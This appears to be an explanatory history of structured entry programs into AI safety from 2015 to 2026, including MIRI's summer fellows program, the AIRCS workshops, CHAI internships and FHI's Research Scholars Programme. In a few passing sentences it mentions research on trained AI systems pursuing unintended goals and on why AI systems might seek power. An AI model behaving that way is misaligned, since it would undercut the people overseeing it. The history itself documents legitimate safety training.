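# Structured entry programs into AI safety, 2015 to 2026

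## What is an entry program, and why did AI safety create its own?

An entry program in AI safety admits newcomers for a limited period of structured preparation for work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Programs last from a few days to two years. A cohort is the group admitted to one run of a program, and most research programs call their participants fellows. This history starts in July 2015, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, opened a three-week summer program for mathematicians and computer scientists. By late 2026, programs ranged from free part-time courses to residencies paying salaries of up to $285,000 a year.

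AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes the technical side as the search for ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) divides the field into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, the control of systems already in use, and "societal resilience", meaning preparation for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. In 2015 the field's focus was narrower. Most people in it were asking whether a future machine far more intelligent than any human would pursue the goals its makers intended, which researchers call the alignment problem.

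### The field around 2015

Very few people worked on that problem. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) reports fewer than five full-time researchers in mid-2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) roughly estimates spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre in Oxford, then about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The growth in spending probably overstates the growth in the number of researchers, because several moved from nonprofits to AI companies, where each cost far more and may have done about the same work.

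A mathematics student who read Bostrom's book in 2015 and wanted to help would have found hardly any degrees in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) named a PhD as the natural next step, preferably at a top-20 department of computer science or mathematics, though it added that some people could skip it. A PhD offered general training in a neighbouring subject, and the student would have had to work out the connection to safety largely alone. The guide also warned of professional risk, because the wider academic community had not absorbed the topic or come to respect it.

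Supervisors were also scarce. At the end of 2016, AI Impacts counted seven research fellows (staff researchers) at MIRI, the largest technical group. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time people, most of them recently arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one. That makes roughly a dozen potential supervisors, not counting professors who had recently won their first grants in the area. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that few people at the specialist organisations had much experience of mainstream AI research, and that the culture of mainstream AI gave its own researchers little reason to work on these risks.

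MIRI's December 2015 newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute shared in *MIRI's December Newsletter Is Live*, advertised three research posts at a new joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. But such posts are of little use to someone who has not done any research.

Oddly, employers were complaining of a shortage at the same time. 80,000 Hours interviewed academics, company managers and the head of MIRI, and concluded that some organisations, especially those with strong academic ties, found it harder to identify researchers they wanted than to raise money. MIRI also described its own "talent bottleneck", but it did so just before a fundraiser, in a post that also asked for money to grow, so its claim deserves slightly less weight. The 80,000 Hours findings are not wholly independent of MIRI's account, since its head was among those interviewed. Still, the general picture seems right. Money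 had begun to arrive, but people who wanted to do the work had no obvious way to become employable in the field.

### Why not leave it to the universities?

Universities are the usual answer to a problem like this, and the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, tried them early. The foundation, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, adopted what it called field-building, work meant to increase the number and skill of the people in a research field. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) describes a chicken-and-egg problem: a research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where the two can meet, but each is hard to get without the others. Open Philanthropy therefore made large grants to established professors, including Stuart Russell in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and planned a fellowship for doctoral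 students, which it introduced in 2018.

This route was reasonable because academic machine learning already contained people with most of the necessary skills. Dewey argued that reaching PhD students was among the best options even if powerful AI came soon. Academics were also more interested than the field's reputation suggested. When the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, offered grants funded by $10 million from Elon Musk, it received over 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

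MIRI started its own program instead of waiting for universities to train researchers, partly for reasons specific to MIRI. It studied what reasoning, goals and decisions are for an ideal agent, a subject it called agent foundations. GiveWell observed that this involved more formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning does. A doctorate in machine learning would not have taught the subject, but MIRI could teach it in a short program and see candidates at work before hiring them. *2015 in review* (Malo, 2016) traces two job offers directly to that summer's events.

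The more general attraction of an entry program, which outlived MIRI's programs, is that it gets around Dewey's circle. It needs a handful of researchers willing to give a few weeks, and it can begin before any department accepts the subject as respectable. Speed also matters to people who think the technology may arrive within a couple of decades, since a doctorate takes up much of that time.

The drawback of a separate program is that participants leave without a degree and learn the subject as the hosts see it. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that promoting lines of research without the support of leading AI researchers could lead the profession to take the whole subject less seriously. That objection was strongest when the programs taught MIRI's mathematics and has weakened now that researchers at the leading AI companies act as mentors.

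The foundation eventually funded both routes. As early as 2016, it had listed fellowships under "pipeline building" among its planned grants. It is now called Coefficient Giving, and Asya, who works on its capacity-building team, reports that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly with AI in mind. That is over 80 times what AI Impacts estimated the entire field spent in 2014. Independent training programs are among the largest grantees.

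### The main organisations and funders

MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and was the first organisation to train newcomers in alignment on any scale. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, teaches reasoning and decision-making techniques and ran the 2015 summer program with MIRI. The university centres include FHI, which operated in Oxford from 2005 to 2024; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity in general; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened in Berkeley in 2016 under Russell. The most relevant AI companies are Google DeepMind; OpenAI, founded in 2015; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Two Berkeley nonprofits often appear as hosts: Redwood Research, a technical safety research laboratory, and Constellation, a research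 centre where many safety organisations share space.

Coefficient Giving has been the steadiest large funder. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records several others. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and has come to favour grants to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The FTX Future Fund began funding the field in 2022 and collapsed that November with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, FTX, leaving the projects it had funded in doubt. Governments started funding the field later. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists the British government's AI Security Institute as a funder alongside Coefficient Giving.

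### Six formats

Programs differ more in what participants do each day than in subject. At a workshop, participants spend a few days on lectures and open problems, learning what the field's questions are while the hosts see who is good at them. An intern works inside an organisation for longer, on a task that suits the organisation. MIRI's interns in 2015, for example, polished older results and wrote code for a project in type theory. In a reading-group course, small groups discuss set texts each week with a facilitator. A bootcamp is full-time and replaces the texts with programming exercises in machine learning. In a mentored research program, each participant carries out a project under an established researcher. A residency is for people who can already work independently, and it usually pays them a salary to do so for months or years.

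The last three rows of the table are based on *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory of the terms programs offered in November 2026. The first three rows describe common practice more loosely.

| Format | Typical length | Pay | Entry requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | A few days to three weeks | None; the host often covers costs | Strong mathematics or computer science for the research workshops | Knowledge of the open problems; contacts; now and then a job offer |
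| Internship | A summer or several months | Stipend or wage | A relevant degree, finished or under way | A piece of work for the host; sometimes a job |
| Reading-group course | Several weeks, part-time | None; usually free | Few or none | Background knowledge and contacts |
| Bootcamp | 4–5 weeks, full-time | None, but travel, housing and meals are free | Python; basic linear algebra, calculus and probability | The engineering skills that research programs expect |
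| Mentored research program | 10 weeks to 5 months, full-time; some are part-time and remote | Stipend, for example $1,250 a week or £15,000 in all | Technical or other expertise; often no PhD or publications | A paper or project; sometimes further funding or a job |
| Residency | 6 weeks to 24 months | Usually a salary; $155,000–$285,000 a year at the best-documented one | Evidence of serious independent work or technical leadership | A longer research agenda, a new organisation or a permanent post |

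Program names don't reliably indicate format. MIRI's 2015 "fellows program" lasted three weeks and was closer to a long workshop, while many of today's fellowships are mentored research programs. Anthropic's new residency is for established technical leaders and can be as short as six weeks, compared with 10 to 13 weeks for the ERA, MATS and LASR Labs fellowships.

Pay is also hard to compare. The Astra Fellowship at Constellation pays $8,400 a month and MATS, the largest of the mentored programs, pays about $5,400, but MATS also houses its fellows in Berkeley. Larkin's directory lists only free or funded programs, so it cannot show how many charge a fee.

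The entry requirements make admission sound easier than it is. According to a May 2026 roadmap cited by Larkin, selective full-time programs accept around 3–10% of applicants, part-time remote ones closer to 20%, and Anthropic's fellowship about 1.6%. With odds like these, the formats have settled into a rough order, and people in the field speak of a talent pipeline, the sequence of programs and jobs by which a newcomer becomes an employed researcher. In the forum post *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines*, Roman argues that an applicant with no experience has little chance at MATS and suggests first trying a BlueDot Impact course, the ARENA bootcamp and SPAR, a remote mentoring program. Many people skip steps in this order, which developed without an overall plan over about a decade as organisers added one format after another.

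### Four periods

| Period | Programs that began or ended |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | **Began:** MIRI Summer Fellows Program; AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops; AI Safety Camp; CHAI internships. **Ended:** MIRI's summer program and workshops |
| 2021 to 2022 | **Began:** AGI Safety Fundamentals (now BlueDot Impact's courses); MATS (at first SERI MATS); the Cambridge fellowship now called ERA; Redwood Research's bootcamps, MLAB and REMIX |
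| 2023 to 2024 | **Began:** SPAR; LASR Labs; Astra Fellowship. **Ended:** Redwood Research's bootcamps |
| 2025 to 2026 | **Began:** Anthropic Fellows Program; MATS Residency; Generator Residency; Anthropic Residency |

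## How did MIRI find and train newcomers between 2015 and 2020?

MIRI rarely hired researchers it had not already worked with, so it also used its training programs to get to know people. A newcomer usually studied one of MIRI's open problems, attended a workshop, did paid part-time research and then, if both sides were still interested, joined the staff. In 2015 there were, by Malo's count, six summer workshops, 36 local MIRIx meetings and the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP). In 2018 MIRI added a series of short workshops for programmers, which soon became its main source of recruits.

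### Workshops and local groups

Volunteers organised the MIRIx events, sometimes in somebody's living room. Some groups studied the problems in MIRI's research guide, and others tried to solve them. MIRI listed the groups on its website and paid for the snacks. The events cost very little and let people who lived far from any AI safety researcher find out whether they liked the subject. MIRI also noted who did well.

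The next step was MIRI's own workshops in the Bay Area, which were almost a requirement for research candidates. MIRI paid all expenses, including international flights. At the first workshop of 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed a conjecture linking the lengths of mathematical proofs to counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Sam Eisenstat later disproved both the conjecture and a revised version. MIRI still hired Garrabrant, first as a research associate. That role had mostly been unpaid until a successful fundraiser that summer allowed MIRI to pay for it. He joined full-time in December, and by 2018 he was leading MIRI's work on agent foundations.

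### The summer fellows program

The first MSFP, which CFAR ran for MIRI, was a last-minute idea. CFAR announced it so late that many possible applicants had already planned their summers, and at first made it conditional on finding at least 14 good participants. The organisers considered waiting a year, but went ahead partly because AI risk had just become more respectable and mathematicians who would have been hard to interest in 2014 were now applying. The program ran from 7 to 26 July, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. It was free, had no formal prerequisites, and mixed people who knew the mathematics with people who knew CFAR's material so that they could teach each other.

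CFAR's stated intent was to boost participants as far as possible in four skills. It kept that wording for the 2018 program, whose announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2018), sets the four out:

- CFAR's techniques of applied rationality, at both introductory and advanced level.
- Epistemic rationality, or the forming of accurate beliefs, applied to the foundations of AI and other philosophically tricky questions.
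- Forecasting, both of AI itself and of attempts to align it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the model here.
- Technical alignment research, done while paying attention to one's own habits of thought.

The 2018 program offered crash courses in reflection (how a system can reason about itself), decision theory and logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted. Malo illustrates it with the digits of π. Someone who has looked at enough of them should guess, without a proof, that 3 and 8 appear equally often. The same person should also respect known logical relations, so that if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. In 2015 MIRI found one algorithm that met the first demand and another that met the second, but the two seemed incompatible. The subject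 suited a short program unusually well because a bright mathematician could grasp this kind of puzzle in an afternoon and start looking for a solution.

The two job offers that Malo traces to the summer of 2015 went to Garrabrant and to Mihály Bárász, who planned to join later. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) attributes one full-time and two part-time researchers to the 2015 program specifically. Both counts may be right, since the first covers offers and the second covers people who had started work, but it is hard to credit a hire to one event when the same person attended several. Another participant, Nick Tarleton, studied the consequences of proposed goal systems for AI during the program. He joined MIRI as an engineer two years later, after working as lead architect at a search startup (MIRI, 2017).

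The second program, in June 2016, was deliberately smaller. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) presented it as a crash course in MIRI's current research that would also serve as a retreat where staff and possible collaborators could work together. It had 14 attendees, among them startup founders, undergraduates and assistant professors, and lasted 16 days:

| Phase | Length | What participants did |
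|---|---|---|
| CFAR retreat | 4 days, then a rest day | Learned reasoning and decision-making techniques |
| Research agenda | 2 days | Took a course on the problems MIRI was working on |
| Joint research | 3 days, then a day off | Worked on research topics together, as at a MIRI workshop |
| Mixed activities | 3 days | Practised forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, met MIRI researchers one to one, discussed "security mindset" (the habit of looking for ways a system could fail) and planned later collaborations |

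The rationality retreat lasted longer than either the course on the agenda or the research. MIRI said the program's two primary aims were to develop computer scientists' problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition and to immerse them in its research. It called hiring a secondary benefit.

That same summer MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute ran a 22-day colloquium for established AI scientists, with 17 talks and four weekend workshops. More than 50 people came from 25 institutions, but only about 15 were present on any given day, and attendees told MIRI they would have liked more structure. MIRI concluded that it should make such events shorter and more like its old workshops. The fellows program did not have this attendance problem because its participants all arrived together and stayed.

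MIRI received 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and over 170 for 30 places in 2018, according to MIRI (2018). The 2018 program, called the AI Summer Fellows Program, lasted 18 days and was more mathematical than its predecessor. It ended with a "blogathon", in which participants wrote up new analyses for the public. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists some of the results, including a post on the difficulties of defining a utility function and another on why an agent that learns from human behaviour cannot learn values that humans have not learned yet.

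The program was also somewhat detached from mainstream machine learning. In 2018, one researcher pointed out under the announcement that the dates clashed with three AI conferences, and said he would otherwise have been interested in coming. The organisers replied that academic terms and staff availability had left them little choice, and promised to check the conference calendar the next year.

By then MIRI also ran an internship. Six interns spent ten weeks there in the summer of 2018 and attended the fellows program. They worked mostly on "tiling agents", a line of research on how an agent could build successors that it has good reason to trust. They also held a joint workshop with the interns at CHAI, Russell's centre in Berkeley. In all of 2018, MIRI hosted nine interns for about two and a half months each, at a cost of roughly $170,000, and made formal job offers to two of them. Evan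 Hubinger, a MIRI intern who later joined the staff, was the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained system might come to pursue goals other than those it was trained for.

### What had changed by August 2019

CFAR and MIRI held their fifth summer program from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) counts 31 fellows, more than twice as many as in 2016. MIRI's *Applications are open for MSFP* (2019) and its fuller version elsewhere show that the organisers had also rewritten the list of four skills. Applied rationality still came first, under the new heading "Doing rationality inside a human brain". Epistemic rationality now centred on "deconfusion", which meant noticing where one's ideas fail to connect and asking why one believes what one does about future AI. The list no longer included crash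 courses in particular branches of mathematics.

Two broader aims replaced them. The first was for fellows to know the main disagreements among leading researchers and be able to follow and judge the reasoning behind competing alignment proposals. The 2016 course had covered MIRI's own agenda. In 2019 the fellows still got a grounding in MIRI's perspective, but they also heard about other agendas from two visitors, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch. The second aim was what the organisers called generative research skill, the ability to find a good question and make progress on it with other people.

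Fellows now spent part of their time following their own interests and confusions, and part attempting research directly. They practised "double crux", a CFAR technique in which two people who disagree look for the underlying belief that would change both their minds. Towards the end they had a day for writing, and many of the posts went up on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's informal discussion.

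This made sense because MIRI no longer made up most of the field. It also suited MIRI, which by 2019 kept much of its newer research private and could not have taught it to visitors.

### Rationality training beside the mathematics

The program began with four days of exercises in clear thinking, which might have puzzled a mathematician who had signed up to study decision theory. MIRI included them mainly because it thought the field lacked its basic concepts. Its fundraising appeal at the end of 2019 asks readers to imagine a world without calculus, in which a few people suspect that something is missing, and to consider what habits would give them the best chance of finding it (MIRI, 2019). Nobody can teach an undiscovered idea from a textbook, so the best a program can do is make people better at noticing when they are confused.

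Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, described the organisation's own progress similarly. He said he and his colleagues would get stuck, stare at the obstacle for hours and then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. If research consists largely of catching one's own mistakes like this, practice in doing so is part of the training.

The effect on participants was also a concern. Some people are very distressed by the idea that AI could kill everyone, and others let the stakes overwhelm their judgement. Anna Salamon of CFAR, who led the later workshops for programmers, preferred people to take in the subject at their own pace. Many came to a workshop, returned to their jobs for some months while they absorbed the ideas, and then came back for another.

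A more mundane reason is that staff at MIRI's partner, CFAR, already taught this material for a living. MIRI might have built a different program with a different partner.

The evidence that the training improved anyone's research is thin. CFAR asked participants at its general workshop in July 2019 whether they were glad they had come, and the average answer was 9.6 out of 10, but that measures how much they liked the workshop. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who taught at the programmers' workshops, said in late 2019 that exercises there had helped him a lot, but that he had got much less from the standard CFAR course. The summer program became more mathematical in 2018, and MIRI judged it more successful than earlier ones at exploring alignment problems in depth and starting collaborations. That could be evidence for teaching more mathematics and less of everything else, but the applicant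 pool had also more than tripled, and a stronger cohort would have produced better work under almost any timetable.

### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

In 2017 MIRI opened new lines of research that involved building software. It announced that it wanted about ten more research staff by the end of 2019, and it expected engineers to be easier to find than people who could do its mathematics. Much of the new work used Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. The summer program was a poor way to meet engineers for this work because it took more than two weeks, happened once a year and appealed mainly to mathematicians who already cared about alignment.

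MIRI found and trained newcomers through AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a workshop it ran with CFAR from February 2018. MIRI paid the direct expenses, and some of its researchers taught. At first, participants came by invitation only. According to the workshop's web page, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, MIRI looked for them largely in communities whose style of thinking seemed suited to the problem of AI risk, such as functional programmers. Participants did not need a previous interest in AI safety. In practice, they did not need to be computer scientists either, since mathematicians also came and at least one economist was invited.

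Before AIRCS, CFAR offered a similar workshop for machine learning researchers in the summer of 2016, as one of that year's *Four free CFAR programs on applied rationality and AI safety*. The workshop had four days of standard rationality training and one day of discussion about the long-term effects of AI. CFAR considered it a one-off experiment. AIRCS had smaller groups, more material on AI risk and more time for one-on-one conversations.

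MIRI paid for participants' flights from anywhere in the world, as well as their lodging and food. It met them in Berkeley and drove them two hours to Bodega Bay, where they stayed in a former bed-and-breakfast. MIRI gives the length as four days in one place and four and a half in another, and the announcement of the 2019 summer program gives it as five, probably because they count the days of arrival and departure differently. A CFAR staff member put the usual group at about 15 people, though one participant remembered around 20.

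Sessions lasted a little over an hour, with long breaks between them. The staff split participants into small groups, reshuffled them often, and repeated each class until everyone had taken it. About half the material resembled CFAR's other courses and covered skills such as settling a disagreement or noticing that one has answered an easier question than the one asked. The rest was about AI, including when powerful systems might arrive, what different researchers thought the technical problems were, and what one might do about them. In one class, Shlegeris compared the computing done by all the brains in evolutionary history with what computers could do at the time or would soon be able to do, drew a conclusion about when human-level AI might be possible, and asked the group what was wrong with his argument. In the evenings there were games, night walks and talks by participants on whatever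 they liked, which one year included category theory and quantum circuits.

MIRI reported eight AIRCS workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, with ten planned for 2020. Workshops took place about every two months, or six times a year, according to the 2019 summer program's announcement, and about nine times a year since February 2018 according to a CFAR staff member. MIRI's annual totals are the most precise, and eight a year falls between the other two estimates. The last workshops took place in early 2020, before the pandemic.

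AIRCS worked as a recruiting tool on a small scale. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had written software for self-driving cars, attended one of the early workshops and later joined MIRI. Among the 2018 participants, MIRI counted one who had joined its full-time staff, four who had taken internships and about ten with good prospects of joining within a year. Eight workshops of 15 people would make about 120 places, though a few people attended more than once. By August 2019, eight alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, at MIRI or elsewhere, and about half of them told CFAR that the workshops had played a substantial part.

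A year and a half of workshops with free flights led to only about four jobs. But MIRI's research team was small, with just 20 people after a new recruit arrived in February 2020, and by the end of 2019 most of its hires and job trials came from AIRCS. MIRI had also nearly met its hiring target, with eight new research staff in two years and a ninth on the way. The engineering team grew more slowly than Shlegeris had hoped. In late 2018 he predicted about ten engineering hires within a year, but a year later he reported about five. By then he had decided that MIRI had to be more selective about technical ability than he had thought.

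MIRI also tried paying people to retrain. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 in 2018 to support a few strong candidates for three to six months while they prepared for alignment work. MIRI made two grants that year, totaling $54,000. One went to Carroll Wainwright, who became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups.

### A workshop that was also a job interview

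Arthur Milchior, a logician from France, wrote a long, detailed account of attending AIRCS as a job applicant. MIRI recommended it to its supporters, together with the staff's replies, in its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

Milchior applied to MIRI in 2019 after Shlegeris publicly urged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to do so. He took an online programming quiz, had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher and then completed a 14-hour programming task over two days. MIRI paid him more for two hours of the task than a French doctoral student earned in a day. It invited him to an AIRCS workshop so that staff could meet him before deciding whether to offer him an internship. MIRI turned him down a few days after the workshop.

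He said he enjoyed much of the workshop, but he found it hard to be as frank as the exercises required while he was applying for a job. CFAR's classes used participants' personal problems as practice material, and one of his largest problems was that he needed a job. In "circling", a group exercise in putting one's feelings into words, he was supposed to be open in front of people who might have a say in hiring him. He also had to fill in a feedback form on the workshop before he knew the result of his application. When he raised the matter with a staff member, he was told to think of AIRCS as a place to meet people, not as an interview. He found this unconvincing, and still did after he was rejected.

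Shlegeris, who had handled the application, replied at length. He thought Milchior had misinterpreted several remarks, and believed he had warned applicants about the awkwardness beforehand, but he agreed with the central point that the workshop had made the difference to the decision. He had guessed in advance that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit straight away, but had thought him clever enough to be worth taking a chance on. He called the situation awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. Milchior answered that hearing that guess before he came would have helped him a good deal.

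Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that she hoped people would go on from it to many different careers in AI safety. She also denied Milchior's report that she had set a rule against discussing AI risk with people who had not asked about it. She said she had shared her own usual practice as advice. CFAR kept adjusting the format in response to complaints like his, but slowly.

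Milchior acknowledged that the rejection had probably coloured his account and that he had misremembered some conversations. One speaker corrected his version of a talk on simulating a worm's nervous system. This doesn't weaken his main complaint, because the recruiter confirmed the facts behind it. It is less clear how common his experience was. Most participants had not applied for a job, and a commentator who knew the scene thought the strain had affected Milchior more than most, but added that the same tension was present at many social events in the field.

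A second problem came from MIRI's policy of not disclosing its research by default. Its staff could tell applicants why the work mattered much more easily than what it involved, and Milchior left Bodega Bay without knowing what he would have done at MIRI if it had hired him. Someone who already trusted MIRI's judgement might accept that, but AIRCS was meant to reach people who had little reason yet to trust it.

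### Was CFAR a recruiter for MIRI?

CFAR presented itself as a teacher of general reasoning skills, and most people who paid for its ordinary workshops came to learn them. Some observers suspected that its real purpose was to supply MIRI with staff. In an online discussion in October 2021, one of them estimated that CFAR was about 60% a way for MIRI to recruit and 40% something else. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, though the pandemic period was unclear, but that it was no longer true.

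Another participant in the discussion, who had worked at CFAR and was leaving as AIRCS grew, wrote that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's effort, programs and teaching had nothing to do with recruiting for MIRI. The exceptions were a few programs run for that purpose, especially MSFP, and ordinary workshops, where the staff looked out for people who might suit MIRI. By this account, the balance shifted between 2018 and 2020, as AIRCS grew from a fairly independent project of a few staff members into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

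CFAR's figures support the division but make 60% look high. In its progress report for 2018 and 2019, CFAR (2019) describes AIRCS as a workshop to "recruit and train" programmers and says AIRCS took up roughly one third of staff time. The summer program would add to that, and so would the informal scouting, which nobody measured. During those years CFAR also ran its general workshops in California and Prague, trained new instructors and helped with camps for gifted teenagers. Still, it kept its total workshop days about constant while AIRCS grew, so the new program took up time that would otherwise have gone to other workshops.

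Part of the dispute was about what counts as recruiting. MIRI said openly that it generally hired its agent foundations researchers from people it had met through visits and events such as the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), and applicants could see MIRI's involvement from the program's name. The complaint is stronger for the ordinary workshops, where people who came to improve their reasoning may not have known that staff were also looking for future MIRI researchers.

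CFAR did little public work in 2020 and 2021. Salamon expected CFAR would no longer recruit for MIRI in the same way, because MIRI had discontinued the research it needed the programmers for. She was still interested in running workshops like AIRCS, and invited potential funders and instructors to get in touch.

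## What did university centres and volunteers offer before 2021?

While MIRI was recruiting for its own research, newcomers could apply to two university centres, CHAI in Berkeley and FHI in Oxford, and, from 2018, to the volunteer-run AI Safety Camp. Each had to cope with the shortage of experienced supervisors. CHAI relied heavily on doctoral students to supervise interns, though the students were often only a few years ahead of them. FHI hired people it thought could largely direct themselves. AI Safety Camp put beginners into teams and expected them to help each other.

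### Internships at CHAI

CHAI's internship began in the summer of 2017 as a joint experiment with MIRI. Most interns were to stay for twelve weeks from early June. Applicants sent a piece of technical writing and a research proposal of one or two pages, aimed at a particular agenda or adviser. The proposal was meant to show that they could suggest a way to make progress on a problem, and they did not have to carry it out. The advisers included Andrew Critch, who worked at both organisations, and two Berkeley doctoral students, Daniel Filan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They offered guidance on research but would not teach the background, so the internship suited people who had already begun learning it. CHAI and MIRI expected to take mostly doctoral students, along with a few exceptional younger students who already had a publication or project.

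CHAI's research was closer to mainstream machine learning than MIRI's. One of its main interests was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell offered projects on a cooperative version, a game in which a robot and a human share a goal that only the human knows. Interns could later use these methods in an ordinary doctorate or an industry job, which was less true of agent foundations.

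Daniel Filan's *Research internship position at CHAI* (2018) advertised the next round of internships in January 2018. In August, CHAI's interns met MIRI's for a weekend workshop on open problems in alignment. CHAI (2018) lists five attendees from CHAI, seven from MIRI and one with no affiliation. MIRI reported six summer interns, one fewer than its number of attendees.

Several of those 13 people became well known in the field. Evan Hubinger later led a research team at Anthropic. Alex Turner proved results about why many different goals would give an AI system reason to seek power, and later joined Google DeepMind. Lawrence Chan became a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Linda Linsefors had already helped found AI Safety Camp that spring. CHAI and MIRI had picked their interns for signs of research ability, so some would probably have done well without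 an internship.

Martin Fukui's *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15* (2019) invited undergraduates and graduate students to apply for 2020. CHAI relied on word of mouth, so Fukui asked readers to tell their friends. The internship moved online because of the pandemic. CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists eight people, of whom three were undergraduates, three were current or incoming master's students, one was a doctoral student, and one had studied mathematics and then worked in finance for a few years.

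Each intern had a narrow topic and one or two mentors. Stephen Casper, a Harvard undergraduate, looked for clusters within neural networks. Eric Michaud, an undergraduate at Berkeley, tried to interpret reward models, the parts of a system that score its behaviour. Harry Giles, the intern from finance, examined the theoretical case for "Boltzmann rationality", a standard model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. CHAI gives his mentor's name only as Lawrence, but this was very probably Lawrence Chan, who had been an intern two years earlier.

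For its 2021 internship, CHAI required a background in mathematics and computer science (CHAI, 2020). Research experience in machine learning was a strong advantage but not essential, and professional software engineers could apply. Interns joined the centre's lunches and weekly seminars, and their projects might lead to a workshop or conference paper. *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13* describes a later round in which CHAI reviewed applications, set a programming test and then let mentors interview the people they wanted. An applicant with several offers could choose between mentors. The program stayed small because CHAI could take only as many interns as its mentors were willing to supervise. The internship is still running, and according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, most projects now lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author.

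### Two paid years in Oxford

FHI opened its Research Scholars Programme in 2018. About two weeks before the July deadline, *FHI Research Scholars Programme*, a LessWrong post, recommended it to new graduates who could find no way to work on important problems within academia, and to people stuck in unrelated careers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the main organiser, gave examples of questions scholars might take up, such as whether AI or biotechnology was more likely to transform the world within two decades, and how the existence of intelligent aliens would affect us.

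The program covered more than AI. FHI called the common subject macrostrategy, the study of which actions matter most for the long-term future. According to FHI's *Research Scholars Programme*, scholars had to do some research but could also advise governments, write software or set up new institutions. FHI discouraged people who already knew what they wanted to work on, since they might do better starting a PhD with experts in the subject. It also discouraged people who wanted detailed management.

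Scholars kept most of their time for their own projects. Up to four times a year, they could spend six weeks on a defined research project under a supervisor, and in the second year they took on a larger project of three to six months. They met a personal adviser every fortnight and reviewed their progress every quarter with an advisory board whose members they had chosen.

Nine of about 150 applicants started in October 2018, and the next round admitted ten of about 250. A member of the selection committee recalled that just under half of those admitted had been strangers to everyone on the committee. In 2020 FHI advertised around eight more places, starting the following spring. FHI called this group the second cohort, but the program's manager called it the third, which fits the admission figures better.

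About 11 of the first 19 scholars described their experience for prospective applicants in 2020. Many of them valued the freedom most, but several also found it the hardest part. One had previously written a master's thesis in mathematics, where the supervisor proposed the theorem and it was possible to tell whether a proof was right. At FHI the same scholar could use any method from any discipline, but had little idea whether a given paper was good or the work was going fast enough. Another, one of the few philosophers, missed having senior people in the same field. One commenter on the LessWrong announcement recommended the program for its freedom, saying that PhD supervisors tend to push students towards their own favourite topics.

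The scholars' work was varied, as the program's design would suggest. They helped write a paper in *Science* on which government measures had slowed the spread of COVID-19 in 41 countries, and a guide to the impact statements that a machine learning conference had begun to require. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the ten people who left in 2020. Chris van Merwijk joined FHI's AI safety team, Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run a new research institute on forecasting and uncertainty, Cassidy Nelson continued as acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, and Xavier Tierney began a master's degree in economics. There were more direct ways to spend the money if the only goal was to increase the number of AI safety researchers.

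FHI also supported doctoral students. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight fully funded scholarships from autumn 2019, with a desk at FHI and the option of joining the Research Scholars Programme.

### Shorter stays at FHI

FHI's technical internship was more like CHAI's. In 2018 FHI offered paid places of about 12 weeks to work on a specific machine learning project. Earlier interns had helped build a software library for inverse reinforcement learning and had studied systems that learn from a human teacher. Applicants needed a technical background, but not necessarily research experience.

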